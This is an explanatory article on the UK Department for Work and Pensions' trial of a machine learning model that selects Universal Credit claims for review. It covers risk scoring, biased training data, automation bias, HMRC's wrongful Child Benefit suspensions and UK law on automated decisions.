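# The UK trial of an AI model to select Universal Credit claims for review

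## What the department disclosed in November 2026

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the UK's benefits and State Pension, is testing a machine learning model that helps staff choose which Universal Credit claims to check. Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, is a monthly payment to people on low incomes, in or out of work. The model feeds into Targeted Case Review, a programme that checks whether claims already in payment are for the right amount. The trial became public in November 2026 through a letter from the department's most senior civil servant to a committee of MPs. The department has published very little about the model, so most of what outsiders can infer comes from an older one that flags suspicious requests for advances, which are repayable early payments to new claimants.

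### The letter to the Public Accounts Committee

Dame Sarah Healey, the department's permanent secretary, told the Public Accounts Committee in a letter that a "limited live test" of the model was under way. The committee is the House of Commons body that examines government spending, and permanent secretaries answer to it for their departments' spending. Healey was fairly new to the post, as the Cabinet Office's *New Permanent Secretary of the Department for Work and Pensions Appointed* (2026) is dated 11 June. The Independent reported her letter on 18 November 2026. A day later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported both the department's assurance that staff would make all the decisions and a warning from researchers that some claimants might be at a disadvantage.

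According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the committee had already repeatedly raised concerns about how machine learning might affect vulnerable claimants, and had recommended that the department share the results of its fairness tests. The National Audit Office is the independent body that audits government departments for Parliament.

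According to Healey, the model supports the staff who choose cases for review. It does not decide whether a review goes ahead or how much a claimant should receive, and it does not change, suspend or stop anyone's payments. The criteria it uses to flag claims are to stay confidential. If the model underperformed, the department would "consider alternative options".

A "live" test uses current claims, whereas developers can also test a model on old claims that staff have already checked, without claimants noticing anything. In a live test, some people will presumably face a review that they would otherwise have avoided or faced at another time, and others will presumably be left alone because the model ranked them low. Selection therefore has consequences for claimants even if the assurance about payments is accurate.

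A machine learning model, in this setting, is software that estimates how likely a claim is to be wrong. A training procedure adjusts the model until its estimates fit the known results of many past claims reasonably well, so programmers do not write its rules one by one. The model then applies the patterns it has learned to claims that nobody has checked. A high estimate means that a claim resembles earlier ones that turned out to be wrong, but that is not evidence that this one is wrong too. News reports have correctly called the selection model "AI", but people use that label for everything from a simple scoring formula to the systems behind chatbots.

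### What the department has not published

The test's start and end dates are not public. The department has also not said how many claims are involved, so "limited" could mean a few hundred or many thousands. The National Audit Office counted 1.15 million claims reviewed under Targeted Case Review between August 2022 and March 2025, and even one per cent of that would be 11,500 claims.

The facts about each claim that the model uses to make its estimate are also unknown, as are the type of model and the supplier, if the department did not build it itself. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model takes account of a claimant's age or nationality, or of something that tends to go with them, or how easily staff could explain why it flagged a particular claim.

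Perhaps the most awkward gap is how the department will measure success. Healey's promise to consider alternatives if the model underperforms has little force until people outside the department know what the model has to achieve. The department could judge it by the share of flagged claims that are wrong, the money saved, or the staff time spent for each error found. These measures might give different results. A model that found many small errors would look accurate but save little money, whereas the department told its auditors in 2025 that it uses Targeted Case Review to look for higher-value errors.

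The model on trial may be one that was already in development in October 2025, when the National Audit Office reported that the department had one machine learning model in service, for advances, and four more in development and testing. Three of the four targeted particular areas of fraud loss in Universal Credit. The fourth was to support the department's work to "detect and correct fraud and error" in Universal Credit claims, the same words the auditors used for the purpose of Targeted Case Review. The fourth is therefore the most likely candidate, but this is an inference from wording, and neither the department nor the auditors appear to have confirmed it. The department expected at the time to decide by the end of March 2026 whether to put the four models into live service. If the inference is right, a limited test in November suggests that the decision was late or cautious.

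A small trial before wider use would be consistent with how the department has tested other innovations. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published on 21 October 2026, credits the department with test-and-learn methods, in which it pilots and refines an innovation before scaling it up. The auditors also wanted the department to apply good practice more consistently and share what it learns more effectively. These findings concern the department in general and do not show how well it designed this trial.

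### Universal Credit and its wrong payments

In January 2026, 8.4 million people were on Universal Credit, a million more than a year earlier, according to *Universal Credit statistics, 29 April 2013 to 8 January 2026* (2026). Including everyone in the families that receive it, the total is around 15 million, based on figures in the Resolution Foundation's *8.4 million people now claim Universal Credit* (2026). There are fewer claims than claimants because couples claim jointly. *Universal Credit deductions statistics June 2025 to May 2026* gives 3.3 million households as 47% of all those on the benefit in May 2026, which implies about 7 million households. The department can therefore choose from roughly 7 million claims when it selects some for review.

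The mix of claimants is also changing. The government is in the last phase of moving people from older benefits onto Universal Credit, and the Resolution Foundation found that people over 50 made up 65% of the past year's increase in claimants. Half of all claimants now have no obligation to look for work. If the department trained its model on claims from a few years ago, the model is now selecting from a somewhat different population.

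A wrong payment is one above or below what the claimant is entitled to. The Department for Work and Pensions sorts wrong payments by cause, and its "fraud" category is wider than a reader might expect. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) defines the categories as follows.

- **Fraud:** the claimant gave inaccurate or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and could reasonably be expected to understand how this affected the entitlement. There must also be evidence of fraud or a suspicion of fraudulent intent. Suspicion is enough, and no court need have looked at the case.
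- **Claimant error:** the claimant made the same kind of mistake or omission, without any evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent.
- **Official error:** the department, a local authority or the tax authority failed to act, delayed or made a mistaken assessment, and nobody outside materially contributed.

The line between the last two is disputed. In the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the head of the office repeats a long-standing objection that the department sometimes blames claimants for not properly declaring income from other benefits, even though its own records show which benefits they receive. He considers these official errors. The sum involved is small, an estimated £62 million in 2025-26 across the benefits the department measured that year.

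To estimate the rates, a specialist team checks a sample of claims each year. The latest results for Universal Credit, on which the department spent £79.2 billion in 2025-26, are these:

| Type of wrong payment | Share of Universal Credit spending | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment through fraud | 6.8% | £5.42 billion |
| Overpayment through claimant error | 0.9% | £690 million |
| Overpayment through official error | 0.8% | £610 million |
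| All overpayments | 8.5% | £6.72 billion |
| Underpayment through official error | 0.4% | £350 million |

Concealed earnings, partners in the household, and savings or other assets account for more than £6 in every £10 overpaid through fraud. The underpayment figure excludes money that people do not receive because of their own mistakes. The department reports that money separately as "unfulfilled eligibility", which the National Audit Office puts at £3.7 billion across all benefits.

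Counting claims rather than money, the Department for Work and Pensions found that 24 in every 100 were wrong, with 21 overpaid and 2 underpaid (the figures do not sum because of rounding). Staff who picked claims at random would therefore find an error about one time in four, although some errors would be tiny, since the count excludes only those of 10p a week or less. A selection model has to do better than random selection to be worth having.

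The auditors describe the overpayment rate of 8.5% as the lowest since the benefit's full roll-out in 2019-20, and compare it with 9.7% the year before. The department has since revised the earlier figure to 9.5% and does not regard the fall to 8.5% as statistically significant, so chance variation in the sample could explain it. Over a longer period, the share of claims overpaid has fallen from a pandemic peak of 24 in 100, and the department regards that fall as statistically significant.

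Even so, Universal Credit made up 68% of all benefit overpayments by value in 2025-26. The National Audit Office qualified the department's accounts for the 38th year because fraud and error meant it could not confirm that all the spending was as Parliament intended. The department now aims to cut overpayments to 2.8% of welfare spending by 2028-29, on a measure that also includes the old tax credits.

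### The written answer of 22 October

On 22 October 2026, four weeks before the Independent's story, Lilian Greenwood answered a parliamentary question for the government from Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP. Spencer had asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023 and what proportion were upheld. He also asked for the rates by protected characteristic, meaning attributes such as age, disability and race on which the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination. Greenwood's answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), reads at first like a denial. It says the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gives no referral figures.

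That statement and Healey's letter can both be true. A Targeted Case Review checks whether a payment is correct, and any error it finds may be innocent or the department's own. Greenwood listed the reviews separately from the extra staff for counter-fraud teams. The word "directly" narrows the answer further. Suppose the model flags a claim, a member of staff picks it for review, and the reviewer suspects fraud and passes it to investigators. The model helped start this process, but a person made the referral, so on Greenwood's wording it would not count as an AI referral.

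The older model for advances supports this reading. The department has used it since May 2022 to look for likely fraud, and a caseworker reviews the requests it rates riskiest. Unless the department had quietly withdrawn it, that model was in use on the day Greenwood answered. Her sentence was compatible with its use, again because a person reviews flagged requests before any investigation.

Greenwood's answer looks accurate, but Spencer had asked about "investigation" and Greenwood replied only about fraud investigation. The department could also have addressed the rest of his question with the fairness analysis of the advances model it published in July 2025, which included results by age. It is impossible to tell whether the live test was already running on 22 October without a start date. If it was, Greenwood described the reviews as a check on claims "at risk of being incorrect" without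 mentioning that a model was helping to select those claims.

In her reply, she put benefit fraud at 2.2%, the lowest level since the pandemic. That figure could also mislead, because it covers all benefits, including the State Pension, which accounts for almost half of the spending and has almost no recorded fraud. The rate for Universal Credit, the benefit on which the department is testing the selection model, is 6.8%.

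### Since the disclosure

As of 6 December 2026, the department appears to have said nothing further about the trial. Separately, a cyber-attack in late November disrupted some of its online services, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reported.

On 3 December, Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) included an apology from the department to a claimant in Bristol for the distress she had experienced. Staff had repeatedly opened reviews of her claim, most recently on 12 November. The department also accepted the findings of the Independent Case Examiner, who handles complaints it has failed to resolve. The examiner had found that the department did not follow up her requests to speak to its welfare team. Her reviews began in August 2024, and no evidence connects them with the selection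 model.

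## How a model ranks claims by risk

Software already did most of the selection of claims for Targeted Case Review well before the trial, which changes the method of selection. The National Audit Office found in October 2025 that the department selected claims automatically, either at random or with "simple business rules". *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study of 51 freedom of information requests, reports that the department gave a similar answer in 2023, when it said the reviews used automation but no machine learning.

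### Rules, data matching and machine learning

A fixed rule is a condition that a person has written down. A made-up example is "select every claim with self-employed earnings on which the claimant has reported no change for a year". According to the National Audit Office, the department bases its rules for Targeted Case Review on data, looking for activity, behaviour or circumstances that suggest a higher risk of error. A rule may therefore be based on statistics, but anyone who sees it can tell which claims it will select and why.

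Data matching compares two sets of records about the same person. Currie and Spring found agreements under which the department can check property ownership with the Land Registry, student loans with the Student Loans Company, and earnings and pensions with HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. A match can reveal a specific discrepancy, such as a student loan in the name of someone who has not mentioned studying, and staff can ask the claimant about it.

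Matching works best when the other record is enough to establish the fact. Employers report wages to HMRC through the payroll tax system, and Universal Credit adjusts to those figures automatically. Sir Peter Schofield, then the department's permanent secretary, told a Public Accounts Committee hearing in December 2025 that overpayments on employees' earnings were "virtually zero" (*Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, hearing transcript, 2025). He said this was partly because the benefit's definition of earnings follows the payroll data. For most other facts, he said, data is "only an indication".

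A machine learning model can give a claim a high score even when its records all agree, if it resembles past claims that turned out to be wrong. This makes the technique useful when there is no second record to check a claim against, but staff may have nothing specific to ask the claimant about.

Currie and Spring found that the department's replies and documents often used "data matching", "machine learning" and "Artificial Intelligence" interchangeably. A risk score is not proof of machine learning, since a simple points formula can also produce one. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes a scheme that gives every Housing Benefit recipient a risk score and sends lists of claimants to local authorities. The magazine calls this a "risk scoring tool" and uses the term machine learning only for the Advances model and the pilots that followed.

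### From past cases to a risk score

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* calls the Advances model a supervised binary classifier. The department published this record in December 2025 under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which UK public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. "Supervised" means developers train the model on past cases with known outcomes, and "binary" means there are only two possible outcomes, such as fraudulent or not. The selection model is presumably the same type, though the department has not confirmed this.

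Developers begin with many past claims that have been checked, and record each result as 1 for a wrong claim and 0 for a correct one. They choose the facts, or "features", that will represent each claim, and turn them into numbers. Each feature has to be something the department knew before the check, because that is all it will know about a new claim when the model ranks it.

One of the simplest classifiers, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. With two invented features, it might look like this:

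z = −2 + 1.2 × (1 if self-employed, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × (months since the claimant last reported a change)

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A training program sets the −2, the 1.2 and the 0.1. It starts with arbitrary weights, scores the past cases and measures how far the scores are from the outcomes. A common measure gives each wrong claim a penalty of −ln(score), which is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a score of 0.1. Each correct claim gets a penalty of −ln(1 − score). The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total penalty, and repeats this until the total barely falls. Developers then test the model on past cases that they held back from training, since a model can fit old data closely by picking up coincidences.

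More complex classifiers combine features in ways that are harder to interpret, but they follow much the same steps. The department has not revealed which kind of classifier it uses for advances.

Here are the formula's scores for eight invented claims. The last column shows what a reviewer would find, which the department would not know in advance.

| Claim | Self-employed | Months since last reported change | Risk score | Result if checked |
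|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 20 | 0.77 | Wrong |
| B | Yes | 12 | 0.60 | Correct |
| C | No | 20 | 0.50 | Wrong |
| D | Yes | 4 | 0.40 | Correct |
| E | No | 12 | 0.31 | Wrong |
| F | No | 8 | 0.23 | Correct |
| G | No | 4 | 0.17 | Correct |
| H | No | 0 | 0.12 | Correct |

Three of the eight claims are wrong, so picking at random would find an error 38% of the time on average. With a cut-off of 0.5, staff receive claims A, B and C. Two of these are wrong, so the hit rate (the share of checked cases in which something is wrong) is 67%. But the error in E goes unnoticed, and the claimant behind B goes through a needless review. If the department raises the cut-off to 0.7, staff receive only A. The hit rate rises to 100% and there are no needless reviews, but two of the three wrong claims are missed. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 catches all three wrong claims but leads to two needless reviews,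 and the hit rate falls to 60%.

The model is the same whatever the cut-off. The right cut-off depends on how the department weighs a missed error against a needless review, which training cannot determine. The score also does not measure the size of an error. Claim A might be wrong by £1 a month and claim E by £400. Developers could address this by training the model on a different target, such as overpayments above a certain amount, so the choice of target matters at least as much as the choice of features.

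The Advances model needs a fixed threshold because requests arrive one at a time from people who are waiting for money. Reviews are less urgent, so the department could rank all its Universal Credit claims and work down the list until its reviewers ran out of time. According to the National Audit Office, reviewers completed 924,000 cases in 2024-25, roughly 13 for every 100 households now on the benefit. A claimant's chance of a review would then depend on everyone else's scores as well as their own, and would rise if the department hired more reviewers. Whether the selection model uses a threshold or a ranking is not public.

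### The Advances model

The department built the Advances model after a wave of fraud in 2019. Advances were presumably an attractive target because claimants receive them before the first regular payment, which can take up to six weeks to arrive. Currie and Spring note that the department saw people sharing advice on social media that year about how to commit the fraud.

The best-known figures come from a 2020 National Audit Office report. The DWP quoted them in a data protection impact assessment, an internal analysis of a project's privacy risks, which it later released with many passages blacked out. The department had identified 97,780 suspected cases by the end of 2019. It multiplied that number by an average advance of £1,000 or £1,500 to get a total of £98 million to £147 million. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to the committee's chair, Schofield (2025) cited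 the same report for "around 100,000 fraudulent advances claims", omitting the word "suspected". He also acknowledged that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent, and infers the level from its wider fraud statistics. The original size of the problem and its decline since then are therefore both rough estimates.

Before the pandemic, every advance required a face-to-face meeting with a caseworker. The DWP blamed the loss of these meetings during Covid-19 for a further spike in fraud. The department's own staff developed the model as part of the response, and it went live in May 2022.

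The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch says in a press release, *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, that the model scores almost a million claims a year. The numbers may differ because some requests bypass the model, or because the two counts cover different periods.

When someone asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system sends data from the claim to the model, which returns the probability that the request is fraudulent. The DWP describes the inputs as "claim characteristics" and withholds the details. The National Audit Office says that age is the only protected characteristic among them, and that the DWP includes it because it can affect the value of an advance.

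In the data protection assessment, the DWP says it trained the model on older claims that a fraud investigator had already judged to be advances fraud or not. The model therefore reproduces investigators' past conclusions, which a court may not have confirmed. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, a news report on an earlier audit, refers instead to training on "fraud referrals". If that is literally true, some examples may have reflected only an early suspicion. The DWP listed the risk that its historical data might contain "socially constructed biases, inaccuracies and mistakes", and said it had tested and improved the model to reduce them.

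If the probability exceeds the threshold, the payment pauses and a caseworker reviews the request. The department also sends caseworkers a control group of randomly chosen requests, and does not tell them which referrals came from the model. The stated purpose is to guard against human bias, since a caseworker who knew that every referral was high-risk might expect fraud in each one. The control group also lets the department compare the model's choices with chance and learn the outcomes of some requests that the model did not consider risky.

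The DWP says it retrains the model after launch if performance drops significantly or if a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities between groups.

### The department's other pilots

From 2022-23 the department worked on models for other kinds of wrong payment. UKAuthority lists four Universal Credit pilots, one each for people who live together, self-employment, capital (savings and other assets) and housing. Currie and Spring link four data protection assessments to these pilots. One assessment describes a model trained on a selection of 1 million live cases "at prepayment stage", so the model seems closer to a check on upcoming payments than to a way of choosing old claims for review.

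Tech Monitor reported that MPs at a Public Accounts Committee hearing in 2023 worried that a model trained on past claimants and referrals would reproduce old biases. Neil Couling, the official in charge of the project, said he shared the concern. He told them that a person would always make the decision and that the department would start with small numbers so that it could check for bias. He also said that staff received "false positives" along with the flagged cases. He probably meant control cases, because a false positive is a flagged claim that turns out to be correct, and nobody can identify those in advance.

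Jonathan Djanogly, one of the MPs, asked why the department was spending so much if its project found errors in 30% of claims, the same share as random sampling. Couling replied that AI could get a "higher hit rate". The 30% figure probably referred to Targeted Case Review, which the hearing also covered. The department said that programme did not use machine learning at the time, so the exchange is weak evidence of how well any model performed. The committee also heard that the AI would not be ready for deployment for some years.

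That forecast was accurate, since the Advances model was still the only one in service in October 2025. The National Audit Office found then that three models for particular kinds of fraud had been in development since 2022-23, covering self-employed earnings, financial assets and undeclared partners. Housing was no longer on the list, and neither the auditors nor the department appears to have explained why. Two months later, Schofield told the Public Accounts Committee that the department had applied machine learning to advances in "quite a limited way". The department told the auditors that Denmark has around 100 machine learning models to help tackle fraud, which it attributed to computer systems that work together and common data standards across the Danish government.

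No published source connects any of the pilots with the selection model. The three pilots still in development in 2025 are an imperfect match, because each covers a single risk and a Targeted Case Review now covers the whole claim. The department could, however, combine their scores into one. It could also have trained a new model on the results of the reviews, since by 2025 there were enough of them to make a large training set.

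### Claims already in payment

An advance request is a single event at the start of a claim, and refusing it prevents the payment. A claim that comes up for review may have been running for years. The review can correct future payments and turn past overpayments into a debt, but it cannot prevent those overpayments. The department does have much more information about an existing claim, so the model's features could include payment history, reported changes and earlier checks, little of which exists for a new claimant.

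Reviews also have a wider aim than the Advances model, since they check for any wrong payment and the model is used to detect fraud. Error accounts for only about a fifth of the money overpaid in Universal Credit, but DWP's fraud figure includes suspected cases, and its *Background information and methodology note* cautions that not all of them will lead to a criminal investigation. If the training data records only whether a claim was wrong, claims will get the same label whether the claimant hid a job, the claimant misread a question about savings or an official miscalculated the entitlement. These claims may have little in common, so a pattern is probably harder to find among them than among claims that used a scam copied from social media.

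Even a correct claim might be labelled as an error. DWP's *Background information* for the 2023-24 statistics includes failure to provide evidence the department requested in its definition of claimant error. If Targeted Case Review records such cases the same way, a model trained on its results could pick out people who struggle to respond to a review.

The department recalculates Universal Credit every month, and a claim can be correct in March and wrong in April because a partner has moved in. Schofield told the Public Accounts Committee that unreported changes like this were one big area of fraud and error. A risk score and the past outcomes behind it can therefore go out of date quickly. The department's own attempts to reduce errors may speed this up. The National Audit Office reports that the department was introducing "periodic redeclaration", which prompts claimants to update their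 details, because reviews had shown how often people fail to report changes. If this works, a model trained on earlier reviews will overestimate the risk of errors that have become less common.

The largest losses tend to arise where there is least data, on self-employed earnings, savings and undeclared partners. Couling told the Public Accounts Committee that "there is no data that proves" two people are living as a couple. When he visited claimants some 40 years ago, he recalled, officials would ask whether people shared a salt and pepper pot. The test has since changed, but he still called it subjective and contested. A model can estimate from indirect signs how likely it is that two people are a couple, but the reviewer who follows up may be no better able to settle the question. The reviewer's decision will then enter the training data as a fact.

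### What past checks leave out

The department knows the outcome only for claims that someone chose to check, and most Universal Credit claims have never had a Targeted Case Review. If developers treated all the unreviewed claims as correct, the model would miss the same errors that past reviewers missed. Leaving them out is safer, but the reviewed claims are not representative. The business rules presumably selected most of them, so a type of error that no rule covered would barely appear in the training data.

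Using the model can make this worse. The National Audit Office notes that the department feeds the results of caseworkers' reviews back into its algorithm for advances. If it does the same with the selection model, the claims the model selects this year will affect the scores it gives next year.

Suppose one claim in five is wrong, among both couples and single people. Staff have checked 500 couples and found 100 errors, but have checked only 20 single people and happened to find two. A model trained on these results puts the risk at 20% for couples and 10% for single people. If the department then reviews only the riskiest claims, all the reviews go to couples. Reviewers keep finding errors in one claim out of five, which seems to confirm the model. The department gets no new evidence about single people that could correct the 10%.

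Reviews would correct an overestimate. If staff had happened to find six errors among the 20 single people, the model would have put their risk at 30% and selected their claims for review, and the results would soon have pulled the estimate back towards 20%. Underestimates can therefore last much longer than overestimates. If the model underestimated the risk for single people, their errors would go undiscovered, and couples would face far more reviews than their error rate justified.

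Checking some claims at random breaks this loop. A random sample of 200 single people would contain about 40 wrong claims, and a result anywhere near that would show that 10% was too low. Random checks also provide outcomes for kinds of claim that no rule or model would have picked. They reduce both problems but don't remove them, because reviewers can still miss errors and rare errors only show up in very large samples. They also put people through a review without any particular reason to doubt their claims.

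The Department for Work and Pensions already makes several kinds of random check. Besides the control group for advances, it checks an annual sample of claims to produce its fraud and error statistics. In 2024-25 that sample had around 12,900 claims across several benefits. Couling told MPs in 2023, according to Tech Monitor, that some 3,000 of the claims in each year's sample were for Universal Credit. At current error rates, about 700 of those would be wrong, which is probably too few to train a detailed model but enough for a useful test of one.

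The department has not said whether the live test includes a random control group. It could build one from the cases that Targeted Case Review already selects at random to check for new types of error.

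## What the member of staff decides

The department's main assurance about the trial is that people stay in charge. How reassuring that is depends on the decision, because a Targeted Case Review involves at least three. Somebody decides to open the review, a reviewer decides whether the claim is right, and somebody decides whether to change, suspend or stop the payments.

### Where the model comes in

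The selection model affects whether a review is opened, and using a risk score for this is new. In December 2024 Andrew Western, a minister at the department, told Parliament that "algorithm driven risk scoring" played no part in selecting cases for these reviews, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). Healey says the model has no role in the reviewer's findings or in decisions about payment.

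The trial may give staff a larger part in opening reviews. Before it, software selected cases automatically, using simple rules or chance, so staff would gain a role in selection if they now choose from the model's suggestions. If they only approve a list, little has changed except how the software draws it up.

Knowing that the model selected a claim could also influence the reviewer's findings. Suppose a claimant's bank statement shows regular transfers from a friend. A reviewer who knows that the model rated the claim as high-risk may suspect an undeclared partner, whereas one who thinks the claim was chosen at random may accept that the friend is repaying a loan. The department has not said whether reviewers will know how a claim was selected.

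An assurance that staff make the final decision can leave out what happens to payments in the meantime. The department used to put Universal Credit claims on hold when its AI fraud detector flagged them, and officials investigated afterwards. The news story *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reported that Neil Couling told MPs the department had stopped doing this routinely because of "feedback from claimants and elected representatives". In the magazine Big Issue's coverage of the change, a spokesperson said that people had always had the final say. That may well have been true, but claimants had to wait for their money while those people decided.

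Healey's assurance covers suspensions too, but it still leaves staff free to suspend payments during a review that the model prompted.

### Why staff do not see the score for an advance

The department deliberately keeps the Advances model's assessment from the caseworker who makes the decision. The caseworker does not know which referrals came from the model and receives no risk rating.

This guards against automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. People can accept a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, which in benefit checks means refusing money to someone who is entitled to it. They can also miss a problem that the machine did not flag, such as an error on a claim with a low score.

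Hiding the risk score makes the caseworker's conclusion more independent of the model's. For instance, a caseworker might receive a request from someone with a new bank account and a recent change of address. Both facts would look like confirmation if they appeared under the heading "92% risk of fraud", but without it the caseworker might think the person had just moved house.

Not telling caseworkers which requests are control cases also protects the accuracy of the department's figures. If caseworkers knew, they might check those cases less thoroughly and find less fraud in them. The model would then look better than it was, and the distorted results could go into the training data for the next version.

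Hiding the score from caseworkers would make little difference if, for example, 19 out of 20 referrals came from the model, because they could assume that any request was probably high-risk. The department has not published the proportion of referrals that come from the model. Other fraud controls also send requests for checking, which should make it harder to guess the source of a particular request.

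There is some evidence that caseworkers do not always confirm the model's flags. In its analysis for 2024-25, the DWP found that caseworkers confirmed flags on some age groups less often than flags on others. Over three years they rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged as high-risk. But the department has not published the total number of requests the model flagged, so outsiders cannot work out how often caseworkers disagreed with it.

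Even the rate at which staff disagree with the model would be hard to interpret, because frequent disagreement might mean that staff think for themselves or that the model is poor. A better test would be to have caseworkers review past cases with known answers, show the model's score to half of the caseworkers, and compare how often each group made mistakes when the score was wrong. The department does not appear to have published a test like this.

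### Advising the person who chooses

The selection model cannot use the same protection at the same point, because it can only help staff choose claims by showing them something. That might be a score, a ranked list or just a set of names, but even from a set of names staff can tell that the model has flagged those claims as worth checking.

The department could still hide the model's recommendation from reviewers, as long as someone else selects the claims. Reviewers would receive flagged and random claims together, without knowing which were which. It is unclear from the published account whether the department does this, whether the same person selects and reviews a claim, or whether the selector can reject a claim that the model recommends.

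These details determine how much staff actually decide. Suppose there is time for 100 reviews. If the model lists 100 claims and a member of staff approves the list, the model has in effect made the selection. If it lists 300 claims with some explanation of each, and staff pick 100 after looking at the records, they have a real choice. Either arrangement could be described as "supporting" staff.

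Time need not be an obstacle. At the 2024-25 rate of 924,000 reviews a year, spending five minutes selecting each claim would take 77,000 hours, or roughly 48 full-time staff. Considering three claims for every one selected would take about 144. That is a noticeable number of staff, but a small one for a programme of this size.

A selector would have little basis for disagreeing with the model. Someone who doubts a high score can check the department's records, but even if they all agree, only a review would show whether the claim is wrong. A selector who rejects a flagged claim that later turns out to be fraudulent may also have an awkward decision on record, whereas nobody is likely to blame them for sending a correct claim to review. Most selectors would therefore probably go along with the model.

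Staff may have more to contribute on questions that the score does not address. They could notice that the department reviewed the same claim a few months ago, or that the claimant is in hospital, and decide to wait. The woman in Bristol whose case Disability News Service reported says that the department kept reviewing her claim even though it knew about her history of suicidal thoughts. Nothing suggests that a model selected her, but a member of staff who knew her history and had the authority to act on it might have spared her some of the reviews, whatever her claim's risk of error.

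Findings from recruitment show that organisations can overestimate how much people contribute to such a process. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers about automated hiring tools between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Many employers had described their tools as support for human decisions, but Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that there was often no meaningful human involvement.

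This is only indirect evidence about the department. Thirty employers are a small group, and the ICO examined whether people took part in decisions, not how far a score sways them. A government department also faces more outside scrutiny than most recruiters. The tasks are similar, though, since a hiring tool and the selection model both select which of a large number of people get a closer look. Employers who called their tools "decision support" may have believed that description was accurate.

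### The child benefit suspensions at HMRC

A case from the tax authority, HMRC, shows that a human decision can achieve little when the check behind it is weak. HMRC pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families, and in 2025 it used travel records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. This was data matching, with no machine learning model or risk score. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what went wrong.

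HMRC began with a pilot in 2024, sending the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned those whose travel records suggested an absence from the UK of at least 12 weeks. Both departments knew that the records could not establish where someone lived, so experienced HMRC staff looked up each match in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll system before contacting anyone. They dropped the case if the claimant seemed to have carried on working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches.

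The full exercise started in August 2025 without that initial check. HMRC had planned to use experienced tax credits staff, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. It considered the payroll records too complicated for these staff to interpret and moved the check to the end of the process. Staff decided this at a workshop, and no senior official had overall responsibility for the exercise. The travel data also covered the previous five years, compared with 12 months in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the exercise began.

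The records were wrong about many families. They came from information that passengers give before a journey, so they included cancelled trips. They covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry or train could appear never to have returned. The same could happen to people in Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border. The Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) mentions a family who were recorded as having emigrated to Italy but had never boarded the plane, because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

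HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and only then asked for evidence. In early September it opened fewer than 300 enquiries a week. In the week of 20 October, after the complaints had begun, it opened 5,240. In all, it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

The latest figures, in a letter from HMRC's chief executive to the Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026), show that by 27 July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and found about 9,300, or 39%, ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people it had contacted were eligible. The Morning Star's figure of 23,000 families "wrongly stripped" of their benefit is therefore too high, but most of the people who lost payments should have kept them.

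The 39% is somewhat uncertain. To clear the backlog, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have accepted some who had left the country. But it also ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making. Staff opened the enquiries and suspended the payments by hand, following guidance. But without the payroll check, they had little information that could contradict the match.

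After HMRC brought back a simplified version of the check, which compares records automatically, it restored 5,327 payments by the middle of November, 22% of the total. Staff had manually suspended these payments even though the information that led to their restoration was already in HMRC's own systems.

HMRC also apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and backdated the payments of those who were eligible. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. When it restarted in March, it restored the payroll check at the outset and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. It added ferry and rail data, and left out people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. At first it opened only 50 new enquiries a week. Marks reports that claimants were ineligible in almost half of the roughly 650 cases it had closed by late July.

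The comparison with Universal Credit is imperfect, because HMRC suspended payments as soon as it selected a case, and the DWP says its model does not suspend payments. The change between HMRC's pilot and the full exercise is probably the more useful warning. A small trial with experienced staff is a poor guide to a larger programme that drops their checks to save time. HMRC has shared its experience, so the DWP has at least had the chance to learn from it.

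### The law on automated decisions

UK data protection law treats a decision differently if no person is meaningfully involved in it. The old rule gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR). These articles came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

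The new rules are more permissive. An organisation can generally make such decisions if it gives people information about the decision, lets them make representations and contest it, and lets them ask for a person to intervene. Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on sensitive information such as health data. Universal Credit records contain a lot of sensitive information, but it is not public whether the selection model uses any of it.

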